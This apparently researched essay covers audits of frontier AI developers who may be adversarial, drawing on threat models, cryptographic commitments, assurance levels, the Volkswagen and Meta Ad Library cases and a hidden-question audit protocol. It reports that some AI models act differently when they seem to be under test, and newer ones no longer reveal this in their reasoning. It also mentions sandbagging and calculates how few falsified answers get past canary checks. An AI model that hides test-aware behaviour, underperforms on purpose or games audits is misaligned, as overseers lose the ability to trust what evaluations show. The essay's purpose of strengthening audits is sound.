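# AI audits that treat the developer as a possible adversary

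## AI audits, threat models and the cryptographic terms they use

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the company that built it, to tell other people whether the company's claims are true. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out a plan for outside audits of the most capable systems. They distinguish verification, which means confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model, from evaluation, which means measuring what a system can do or tends to do. Auditors usually do both with material that the developer gives them, so it is unclear what they can conclude if the developer may be lying.

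The developer trains the model and holds its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The auditor runs tests, reads documents and reaches a conclusion. Regulators, customers, insurers and the public act on that conclusion, mostly without seeing the evidence. Companies also audit themselves, but Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that outsiders place little trust in internal audits, partly because each company runs them differently and seldom publishes the results. An outside auditor has less reason to flatter the company but still gets its evidence from the developer.

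At the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors get black-box access, meaning they can send inputs to the model and see its outputs but cannot inspect its internals. They can query several versions and switch safety filters on and off. They also get written statements from the company, an organisation chart, an account of the training process, and interviews with key staff. All of this comes through the developer, and auditors cannot tell from an answer sent over a network which model produced it. Brundage and colleagues accept that such an audit cannot detect intentional concealment.

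Past audits of online platforms give some reason to worry. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, list a Facebook study during which the algorithm changed without notice, data that companies promised and then delayed or never delivered, and shared data with errors that undermined published research. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such problems are deliberate, since late or faulty data can result from disorganization as easily as from intent. The deception in the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal was more clearly deliberate. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, cite it as an example of software that behaved differently under test than in use, and they see no reason why an opaque AI model could not do the same.

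### Threat models

Security engineers deal with a possible adversary by writing a threat model, a description of what the adversary wants, knows, controls and cannot do. The US standards body NIST (2025) similarly classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

Suppose a developer tells a regulator, "This model fails our dangerous-capability test." The test has 200 questions about breaking into computer networks, and a model fails if it gets fewer than 60 right. The developer wants a low score because the launch depends on it. It may know which queries come from the auditor, and it controls the servers, the logs and the choice of checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved at one moment). Ideally, it cannot see the questions in advance.

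A claim that a model cannot do something, such as break into a network, is hard to verify because a capable model can easily give wrong answers. A model that lacks the ability cannot produce right answers by trying harder. A high score is therefore fairly good evidence of ability, but a low score is weak evidence of inability unless the auditor knows what caused it.

Published threat models differ widely in what they assume about the cheating party. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which deals with companies that sell access to a model and secretly substitute a cheaper one, assumes a rational server that cheats to save money. The server cheats on at least 10% of queries, cannot tell the auditor from an ordinary customer, and never makes a substitution that would raise its computing costs. These assumptions are reasonable for overbilling but fit the dangerous-capability claim poorly, because a company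 with a launch at stake might accept higher computing costs to deceive an auditor. *VET Your Agent* (2025) assumes a fully malicious host for an AI agent, one that may replace the model, tamper with inputs, invent or suppress outputs, and show only the results it chooses. A guarantee that relies on *IMMACULATE*'s assumptions may give no protection against such a host.

### Four kinds of developer

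An honest but mistaken developer believes its claim. Its engineers might present the 200 questions in a format that the model handles badly, accurately report a score of 31, but draw the wrong conclusion from it. An auditor who repeats the test with a better set-up will probably find the error, and the developer will probably help.

A negligent developer makes a claim without checking whether it is true. For example, it might test a model in March, continue training it until June and never repeat the test, so the claim describes an earlier version of the model. The developer does not intend to deceive anyone, but its records may not be detailed enough to show that the claim is false.

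An opportunistic developer cheats when it is unlikely to be caught. It might run the test ten times under different settings and report only the lowest score, or alter a log that nobody can check against another record. It would hesitate to substitute a different model if the auditor had a decent chance of noticing.

A fully malicious developer may falsify anything it controls, including the model under test, the answers, the training records and the staff's account of events, and the risk of exposure does not deter it. The term "adversarial developer" covers both opportunistic and malicious companies, since either will deceive the auditor whenever doing so benefits it and is feasible.

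The opportunistic case has a precise precedent in cryptography, the covert adversary, who will cheat but does not want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell (2007) defined this adversary in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, which concerns protocols that let parties who distrust one another compute a joint result. Existing theory covered semi-honest adversaries, who follow the rules but try to learn more than they should, and malicious adversaries, who may do anything. Protection against the first kind was weak, and protection against the second was too inefficient for practical use. Security against covert adversaries guarantees that honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor.

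How large ε must be depends on the stakes. If a developer gains G from a cheat that succeeds and loses P when the auditor catches it, cheating pays on average whenever (1 − ε)G is greater than εP. Deterrence therefore needs

ε > G / (G + P).

To deter cheating, the auditor must catch more than 90% of attempts if the launch is worth nine times the penalty, but only more than 10% if the penalty is nine times the value of the launch. Aumann and Lindell state that their guarantee does not prevent successful cheating. If the developer is indifferent to being caught, ε is only a detection rate, and detection may come after the dangerous model is in use.

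*Calling Out Cheaters* points out that in the basic covert model, the honest party may know that cheating took place but have no evidence that would persuade a judge. The paper adds a certificate that the honest party can publish to prove the cheating, and that a malicious party cannot forge to frame an innocent one. Regulators and the public are in roughly the same position as the judge, since they did not observe the audit themselves.

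### Distrust in both directions

The developer also has reasons to be cautious. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards, and Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. Cryptographers often assume an "honest-but-curious" auditor, who follows the procedure but reads any information they can access.

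The auditor also needs to keep its questions secret. If the developer sees the 200 questions beforehand, it can train the model to answer them badly, and the test loses its value for this audit and every later one. *Attestable Audits* (2025) therefore calls for keeping both the weights and the test data secret, the weights because they are intellectual property and the test data to guard against cheating. Most of the cryptography in this field exists to let each party check the other without revealing its own secrets.

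### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, the file's hash. SHA-256, a common standard, produces 256 bits, which can be written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and a file with one altered weight almost certainly gives a different one. Finding two different files with the same hash should be practically impossible. An auditor who recorded a checkpoint's hash in March can therefore tell in June whether a file is the same checkpoint, without having kept a copy.

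Hashes are poor at hiding data that is easy to guess. If a developer publishes the hash of the word "pass" or "fail", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The simplest form of commitment solves this by mixing a long random number into the data before hashing. The party making the commitment publishes the hash first and reveals the data and the random number later. The commitment hides the data until then, and it is also binding, because the party cannot later produce different data that matches the published hash. An auditor might commit to the 200 questions before the test. The developer learns nothing about them from the commitment, and afterwards it can check that the auditor did not swap in other questions once the answers were known.

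According to *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking how a model was trained, binding means that a provider cannot change the committed evidence without detection once it has posted its commitments. Binding does not show that the evidence was true when the provider posted it. Lim and Yong (2026) note in *Seal, Then Sample* that records of a model's internal calculations can likewise be consistent in form and still contain values that no honest run would produce.

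A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key. The signer uses that key to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the developer signs the statement "the checkpoint with this hash scored 31 out of 200 on 3 March", it cannot later deny making the statement or change the score without invalidating the signature. A regulator can check this without relying on the auditor's memory. If nobody has stolen the key, the signature proves who made the statement, but it does not prove that the score is right. Secure enclaves, which are hardware-isolated areas of a processor, also depend on signatures to report which software they are running.

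These audits assume that the adversary cannot break the cryptography they use. *Training Witnesses* (2026), for example, assumes a malicious trainer with limited computing power who cannot defeat hashes, signatures or commitments. That assumption is now less safe. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said that the US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected. Both are the sort of company that an AI audit would examine, so a threat model for such an audit now has to specify which algorithms it assumes are secure.

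According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, some popular proof systems rely on mathematics that a large quantum computer would break. Systems built only on hashes look more durable, but their proofs are larger and slower to check. In their scheme, the audited organisation's own software architect records the choice of algorithm and the reasons for it, so that an auditor can review it even decades later.

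### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

In a cryptographic proof, a prover (here the developer) tries to convince a verifier (here the auditor) that a statement is true. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement passes the check. It can fail for mundane reasons, such as when two chips round numbers slightly differently and an auditor who requires an exact match rejects an honest developer.

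Soundness means that a false statement passes only with a small, stated probability. Suppose the developer hands over a record of 1,000 answers, 50 of them false, and the auditor can reliably recompute any answer. If the auditor recomputes 20 chosen at random, the chance of missing every false one is about 35%. If the auditor recomputes 90, the chance falls below 1%. A soundness figure means little without knowing how many false answers it assumes, because if only one of the 1,000 is false, 90 recomputations miss it 91% of the time.

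A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the secret behind it. For example, someone draws a card from a full deck, keeps it face down, and lays out all 26 black cards from the rest of the deck. This proves that the hidden card is red but reveals nothing more about its suit or rank. Similarly, a developer could in principle prove that a committed model scored below 60 on the test without disclosing any of its weights. Scaramuzza and colleagues say that such proofs shift trust elsewhere rather than remove the need for it. The auditor no longer needs the developer to be honest, but does need sound cryptography and a reliable link between the proof and what it describes.

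### Correct computation and relevant computation

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, use the term computational integrity for the assurance that a given output came from running a given program on a given input. A developer could provide this in full by proving, for example, that the file with a particular hash scored 31 on 200 specified questions under specified settings. The proof could still mislead a regulator who wants to know whether the company's model is dangerous, because it establishes only how that file scored on those questions.

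Lim and Yong remark that a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name". A company could therefore keep proving claims about an audited file while serving its customers from another. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap. Improving the proof will not close the gap, because the proof does not cover the running service.

The program may also differ from the model people have in mind, because proof systems generally work on a version of the model with rounded numbers. In early experiments by Lim and Yong, the rounding was so coarse that the model produced nonsense. After a repair, its top prediction for the next piece of text matched the original's about 85% of the time. A model that produces nonsense would score low on any dangerous-capability test, and a proof of that score could still be valid.

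Brundage and colleagues use the phrase "abstraction error" for an audit that is right about the item it examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. A developer keeps many checkpoints, internal research models and versions made for particular customers. An auditor could accurately score one of them at 31 while another, which the auditor has never heard of, would score 150.

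## What the developer controls and what each level of audit assumes

### Where the auditor depends on the developer

When an auditor tests the wrong checkpoint, it is usually because the developer supplied it. Suppose the company facing the 200-question hacking test submits a copy saved before the model's last round of training. The copy scores 31, under the limit of 60, and the auditor concludes that the model going on sale lacks dangerous skills, although nobody outside the company has tested that model. The timing of a test can also mislead the auditor. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then the company's own staff may have been using the model for months, and the auditor can learn little from a good result about the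 risks during that time.

Even when the auditor is testing the right checkpoint, it relies on the developer to return the model's answers. The developer runs the servers, so it decides what instructions accompany each question, which filters are on and how long the model may reason before it replies. A model that scores 31 with little time to reason might score 80 with plenty, and an auditor who saw only the lower score would wrongly report that the model cannot do the work. In the worst case, the developer falsifies the answers.

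Records can mislead an auditor even if every page is genuine. A company might hand over 40 incident reports but leave out the three worst, and the auditor would conclude that its safeguards have never failed badly. Too many records can also hinder an audit. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. Above all, he wants auditors to have access to people.

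The developer may also control what the auditor's readers see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on unusually deep access to the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers have to trust METR's judgment of material they cannot see, and METR depends on Anthropic having shown it everything relevant.

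A narrow audit scope can also mislead the public. If the contract covers only one product and the auditor correctly finds it well protected, the public may make the abstraction error of assuming that the whole company is low-risk.

Finally, the developer owns or rents the chips and administers the software that logs their work. A false log could lead an auditor to conclude that a data centre spent March serving customers when it was training a new model. Auditors who work inside the company also face this problem. METR's six evaluators at Anthropic use equipment and office space that Anthropic provides, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This is a sensible way to prevent leaks, but it means the auditors rely on the company's own machines to examine it.

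Auditors should gain much less confidence from several records agreeing when one party controls all of them, because a training log, a chip-usage report and an engineer's recollection may all come from the same database. An invoice from an outside cloud provider is better evidence, since the developer would need an accomplice to change it.

### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor still has to take on trust. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and their dates for the two upper levels are based on the assumption that large investments begin soon.

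| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 | What auditors still assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already feasible | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them |
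| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Nobody has a completely new way to cheat or an unknown attack on well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, the black-box level, auditors run their own private tests and try for a while to provoke harmful behaviour. They can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard testing, and obvious discrepancies between a company's policies and its documents. They will probably miss abilities that take skill to draw out, and they cannot tell whether staff follow the documents in practice. They could fairly conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a dangerous ability. Brundage and colleagues count METR's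 earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They get gray-box access, a partial view of the model's internals, and can remove all of the model's safeguards. They also see samples of training and testing logs, some of the training data, records of how the company allocated its computing power, and the full safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. They repeat some of the company's tests, look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and compare statistical signatures to check that the model under audit is the one customers use. They interview safety, security, policy and product staff to help them learn whether the company follows its own rules.

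This is enough to catch sloppy work and selective reporting of test results. It is much less likely to catch fraud, because a dishonest developer can keep the evidence out of the sample. Suppose a company has 200 records of safety decisions, and ten of them show that managers ignored a failed test. If those ten are scattered at random and the auditor reads 20 records, the chance of finding at least one is about 66%. But if the company has moved all ten into a project it never mentioned, the chance is zero, however many of the remaining records the auditor reads.

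At AAL-3, every company activity is in scope unless there is a reason to exclude it. Auditors have white-box access to all models and may examine any system, process or decision. They stay for years, follow major training runs and launches as they happen, and use compute accounting to look for undeclared work. Certificates weaken automatically when something important changes. An oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues expect these auditors to catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs.

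An AAL-3 audit leaves open the possibility that someone has tampered with the monitoring or the chips, or that several parties are colluding. Compromised monitoring is especially a problem because it produces reassuring data, so the auditors may grow more confident the longer they watch. Brundage and colleagues therefore think that a very sceptical outsider would not rely on such an audit when the stakes are very high.

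AAL-4 takes its standard from arms control, where a state must verify that a well-resourced rival with a strong motive to cheat is keeping an agreement. Auditors should detect any serious violation before it can cause significant harm. They would inspect buildings without warning, destroy a sample of chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal theft or unaccounted computing power. Several audit teams would work separately, with no shared dependencies, and specialists would test the verification tools by attacking them. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as checking an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, and they expect that governments would have to take part.

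AAL-4 also shares its central difficulty with arms control, since the information that would reassure an inspector is often the information the other side most needs to protect. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called the level infeasible and acknowledged that even a finished version would remain vulnerable to unknown weaknesses in well-studied cryptographic algorithms.

### Audits since January 2026

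When Brundage and colleagues published the four levels, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer. In the same month, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reported in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often had limited access, information and time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

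Outside evaluators' access widened quickly in the autumn. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

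OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, describes the terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert their own training or the controls on them. OpenAI limits what they can access but has agreed to let them explain those limits publicly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

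These projects look closest to AAL-2 in duration and depth, which would put AAL-2's arrival a few months behind the forecast. They do not reach AAL-3 because their auditors have limited access, whereas AAL-3 auditors may look at anything. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage mentions plans for audit pilots at AVERI, a think tank that promotes this kind of auditing, but planned pilots do not show that the upper levels work. The early-2027 date for AAL-3 now looks optimistic.

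Employee-like access probably helps most with an honest or negligent company. An auditor who sits among the engineers can ask awkward questions and notice that a project is missing from a list. But ordinary employees trust the company's dashboards and logs, and the company can deceive them. For example, few of Volkswagen's roughly 600,000 workers probably knew what its diesel software was doing.

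### The Volkswagen case

US regulators tested new cars in a laboratory, on rollers, using a driving pattern that manufacturers knew in advance. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised the test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the software reduced those controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold around 11 million cars with the software worldwide, nearly half a million of them in the United States.

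The official tests did not expose the cheat. A team at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, drove cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. In 2014 the team reported that two Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the cheat in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

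The car in the regulators' laboratory ran the same software as the cars on the road, so a matching hash would only have falsely reassured them. Likewise, checking that an audited AI model is identical to the deployed one is not enough if the model, or the software around it, can recognise a test. The auditor also needs some tests that look like ordinary use.

Such tests are harder to arrange for AI. Anyone could rent a Volkswagen, and researchers can query a public chatbot as ordinary customers, but they can't get access this way to a model that a company uses only internally. Pollution is also easier to measure than ability. An instrument in the exhaust stream measures it in grams, whereas a model's score on a hacking test depends partly on how skilfully the tester sets it up. The regulators could also keep Volkswagen's new cars off the market, while auditors invited by a company usually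 have no such power.

The largest difference is that an AI model may behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to design the deception. In August 2026, Krywko reports, the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The average differences were small, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned longer and more critically when the person asking appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to spot.

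A gap between test and ordinary use is therefore a serious problem, but it doesn't necessarily mean the developer was dishonest. Whether the developer was dishonest may make little difference to the safety of a launch, but it matters a great deal when deciding on a penalty.

### The case for assuming an adversary

The developer often gains from a favourable result and knows far more than the auditor. A poor result can delay a launch, help a competitor or invite regulation. This doesn't show that a particular company is lying, but it gives even well-meaning managers a reason to stop looking once they have the answer they want. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes AI safety claims as resting entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select.

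In aviation, the US regulator gradually delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests perceived undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about the flight-control software involved. Since two people in the right positions were enough to mislead the regulator, it may be a mistake for an auditor to rely on a company's general character.

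Financial auditors have long distinguished error from fraud, but much of the public believes a clean audit rules out both. People will probably misunderstand AI audits in the same way. If a company advertises that it has passed an outside audit, few customers will ask whether it was an AAL-1 audit, in which the auditors took most of the company's statements at face value. Auditors who treat the company as a possible adversary must at least list what it could have falsified.

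### The cooperative view and the costs of suspicion

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, describes a more cooperative kind of review, which it calls confirmatory assessment. Outsiders check whether the developer ran its own tests properly and whether the results support its conclusions. They may repeat selected tests, usually those with surprising results or scores close to a danger threshold. A score of 58 on the hacking test, where the limit is 60, would be a good reason to repeat it. The second run could reveal a scoring error, or show that slightly rewording the questions raises the score above the limit.

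Reviewers can also examine the design of a test without running it. They might ask whether a biology exam measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbes. Reviewers follow the argument from test results to the release decision in what the Frontier Model Forum calls a holistic review. They look for gaps, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The Forum acknowledges that documents describe how a system is meant to work, which may differ from how it works.

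These methods are well suited to a developer that is honest but mistaken, and often to one that is negligent. All of them start from material the developer supplies, so repeating a test on the wrong checkpoint will confirm the wrong score, and a reviewer can find an argument logical even though its central fact is false. The Frontier Model Forum also describes tests in which assessors use their own methods, but these still depend on the developer providing the right model.

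Supporters of cooperation can reply that guarding against a dishonest developer takes money, skilled people and time. Money is probably the smallest problem, since several million dollars a year is little for a company that spends billions on computing. Skilled people are scarcer. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match each role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role. An auditor who spends a month looking for forged logs also has a month less to study whether the model is dangerous, and at most companies the auditor may well find more by studying the model.

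Suspicion also produces false accusations. Suppose one developer in 20 cheats, and a check flags 90% of cheaters but also 10% of honest developers. Out of 1,000 audits, it would flag 45 cheaters and 95 honest developers, so about two-thirds of the flagged developers would be innocent. Auditors can handle this by treating a flag as a reason to investigate further, but the investigation takes time and reduces goodwill.

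A more serious objection is that treating developers as possible adversaries makes their staff less candid. The Frontier Model Forum says that holistic reviews work best when reviewers and developers can discuss problems repeatedly as they arise. An engineer who trusts the reviewers may mention an odd result that no document request would uncover. If the engineer expects the remark to appear in an enforcement case, the company's lawyers will probably answer the reviewers instead.

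Brundage and colleagues cite penetration testing as evidence that tough methods and good relations can coexist. Companies hire testers to attack their computer systems as criminals would, then work with them to fix the weaknesses. The example is encouraging but not conclusive, because a developer hiding a dangerous result, unlike the client in a penetration test, wants its auditors to fail.

Close cooperation also weakens scrutiny. Chiodo worries that auditors who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks will come to see the staff as friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards, also quoted by Krywko, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Auditors who are close enough to the staff to hear an engineer mention an odd result may therefore become reluctant to publish it.

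A sceptical auditor also puts secrets at risk, because it wants weights, code, logs and internal messages, and every extra person or machine with access could leak them. But companies can use secrecy to hide embarrassing facts. Amodei has said that Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, yet outsiders cannot easily check whether a redaction follows that rule. The risk of leaks is a strong argument for limiting what each auditor can carry away, or for methods that prove a claim without disclosing the data behind it, but a weaker argument for believing the developer.

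Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building audits around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or falsify. A regulator can then be more suspicious of some claims than others. Cooperation should be enough to check whether a biology test is well designed, since the developer gains little from a bad test that outsiders can read and criticise. A claim that no stronger model exists warrants more suspicion, because a lie about it could benefit the developer, stay hidden for years and cause severe harm.

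Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. That is a practical starting point. However, auditors who become suspicious later can interview staff again or repeat a test, but they cannot make last year's logs tamper-evident. A regulator that may one day need to treat a developer as an adversary therefore has to require trustworthy records while it still believes the developer is honest.

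## Falsified answers and hidden test questions

### The Meta Ad Library

A company can mislead a regulator without forging records if it knows where the regulator will look. On 31 December 2025, Reuters reported such a case, based on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. According to the report, which Carrier Management (2025) republished, Meta realised that Japanese regulators were searching its Ad Library, a public tool for finding ads on its platforms, as a "simple test" of how well the company was tackling scams. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that users in Japan most often searched to find fraudulent ads. They then ran these searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from the platforms.

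Regulators were using a few searches to judge all the advertising on the platforms, and the deletions made those searches unrepresentative, even though the deleted ads were real scams and nobody falsified a search result. SiliconANGLE (2026), summarising Reuters, reports that the total number of scam ads barely changed. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the tactic "regulatory theatre". Meta rejects that description. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, argues in Identity Week's *Meta removes discoverable scam ads from regulators view according to Reuters* that staff check the library because fewer scam ads there mean fewer on the platform. That inference would be fair if staff had picked search terms at random, but not if they copied the terms they expected regulators to use.

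Japan considered requiring platforms to verify their advertisers but did not impose the rule. It is unclear whether the cleaner search results influenced that decision. According to Communicate Online's *Meta Devised ‘Playbook’ to Delay Action Against Scam Ads, Reuters Report Reveals*, Meta went on to use the approach in the United States, Europe, India, Australia and Brazil. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission*, reports that on 3 December 2026 EU authorities preliminarily found that Meta's handling of scam ads breaks European law. That case concerns how Meta assessed and reduced the risk to users, not the searches.

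Godinot and colleagues cite the Ad Library as a reason for an audit in which the company cannot see which questions count. The less a company has to change when it can see which questions count, the more hiding them helps.

### How few false answers are enough

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or reject loans, and an auditor wants to know whether it treats two groups alike. The auditor sends an audit set of n applications, n₁ from one group and n₀ from the other, and works out the share of each group that the model approves, p₁ and p₀. The demographic parity gap is the difference:

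d = p₁ − p₀.

The model passes if |d| is no larger than a tolerance, ε. (This is a different ε from the deterrence factor in Aumann and Lindell's work.)

If the true gap is too large, the developer can pass by sending a few false answers. Changing one answer moves a group's approval rate by one divided by the size of the group, so a change in the smaller group has the most effect. If that group has n_min members, each change closes the gap by at most 1/n_min. The developer therefore needs at least

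m = (|d| − ε) × n_min

changes, rounded up.

With 400 applications in two equal groups, n_min is 200. A developer whose gap is 0.01 over the limit has to change 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers and can give the other 398 truthfully. Cheating is easier when the groups are unequal: if the smaller group had only 40 members, two changes would hide an excess of 0.05.

### Canaries

An auditor can look for false answers by including canaries, questions to which it already knows the model's true answer. If the developer changes m of the n answers, each canary has a chance of m/n of being among them. The developer may also recognise some canaries and take care to answer them honestly. If q is the chance that it fails to recognise one, each canary exposes the cheating with probability qm/n, and the chance that at least one of k canaries does so is

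1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

With two changes among 400 answers, five canaries and q = 0.8, the chance of detection is about 2%. Fifty canaries would raise it to about 18%. At 2%, a developer that weighs gains against penalties would profit from cheating unless the penalty were about 50 times the gain.

The formula assumes that the auditor knows what the model tells real users. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting these answers either by querying the public service or by paying people to label the questions. Labeling can produce many false alarms, because people give the answer they think is correct and an honest model often gets it wrong. One model in their experiments is right only 67% of the time. Even if the human labels were perfect, that model would disagree with the label on at least one of five canaries in about 86% of honest audits. Answers from the public service are much better evidence,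 especially if the auditor collects them through ordinary accounts before the developer sees any of the questions. Once the developer has seen them, it could make the public service match its false answers, much as Meta deleted ads from its platforms as well as from the library.

### The protocol with hidden questions

Godinot and colleagues make cheating harder by hiding the audit set inside a much larger one. Their protocol has four steps.

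1. The auditor and developer agree on a large candidate set, such as 2,000 loan applications. Either side can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or deletions until it resembles the cases the model handles in practice.
2. The developer runs its model on all 2,000 and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a commitment to the table, which fixes the answers without revealing them.
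3. The auditor picks 400 of the applications at random and retrieves those answers, without the developer learning which ones it took. A cryptographic proof shows that they came from the committed table.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from the 400 answers, compares it with ε, and checks the canaries it has placed among them.

The third step uses private information retrieval, a way to fetch an item from a database without revealing to the database's owner which item it was. In simplified form, the auditor writes a list with a 1 at the position it wants and a 0 everywhere else, then encrypts every entry. The developer multiplies each stored answer by the encrypted entry for its position and adds up the results. Multiplying by 0 removes every other answer, so the total is the answer the auditor wanted, in an encrypted form that only the auditor can decrypt. Since the developer does the same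 calculation on every answer, it cannot tell which one the auditor received.

This takes much less computation than running the whole model on encrypted questions, because the developer computes its answers normally and the encryption covers only the lookup. VeriSimplePIR, the scheme Godinot and colleagues chose, took 1.09 milliseconds to retrieve an item from a database of 128 kibibytes, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers. It took 28 milliseconds at 128 mebibytes and 3.6 seconds at 8 gibibytes. At the smallest size, retrieving 400 answers one after another would take under half a second. These times exclude the preparation. Running the model on 2,000 cases instead of 400 also takes five times as much computation, though this is trivial for a loan model.

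The developer still sees all the candidate questions but doesn't know which of them count. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that the developer can therefore alter its answers to all the candidates, and that passing is little evidence about cases unlike those in the set.

### How many changes the theorem requires

A developer that cannot see the audit set has to allow for the luck of the draw. Even if it brings the gap across all 2,000 applications to exactly ε, a random 400 may show a larger gap. Godinot and colleagues calculate a safety margin

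γ = √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min),

where δ is the risk of failing that the developer will accept. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in the audit set lies within γ of the gap in the candidate set. The developer can therefore be confident of passing if it lowers the candidate-set gap to ε − γ. If that gap starts at d_C, and the smaller group has N_min members in the candidate set, the number of changes is

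(|d_C| − ε + γ) × N_min.

In the loan example, N_min is 1,000. For a 95% chance of passing, δ is 0.05 and γ is about 0.21. With an excess gap of 0.01, the formula gives 220 changes, compared with two in the ordinary audit. Five canaries would catch 220 changes among 2,000 answers about 37% of the time, up from 2%.

The theorem gives a number of changes that is enough for a near-certain pass, but it does not show that a developer who makes fewer will fail. This is weaker than the paper's description of the protocol as forcing a cheat to make many more changes. The inequality behind γ is also conservative, because it has to hold for any pattern of answers. A refinement in the paper's appendix, which accounts for the limited size of the candidate set, already lowers the 220 to 198.

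The example also requires a large tolerance. A gap cannot be smaller than zero, so ε − γ makes sense as a target only if ε is at least 0.21. At that tolerance, the bank could approve 60% of one group and 39% of the other. For a tolerance of 0.05, the auditor would need about 3,500 people from each group in the audit set for the theorem to give a target the developer could reach.

Suppose, then, that ε is 0.21 and the model approves 61% of one group and 39% of the other, a gap of 0.22. A standard normal approximation gives the developer's real prospects, assuming that the auditor draws 200 people from each group:

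| Answers changed, out of 2,000 | Chance that the gap passes | Chance that five canaries expose a change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 43% | 0% |
| 10 | About 52% | 2% |
| 80 | About 95% | 15% |
| 220 | Almost 100% | 37% |

A developer this close to the limit has a fair chance of passing without cheating. Raising that chance to 95% takes around 80 changes, well short of 220, and the canaries would catch the developer about 15% of the time.

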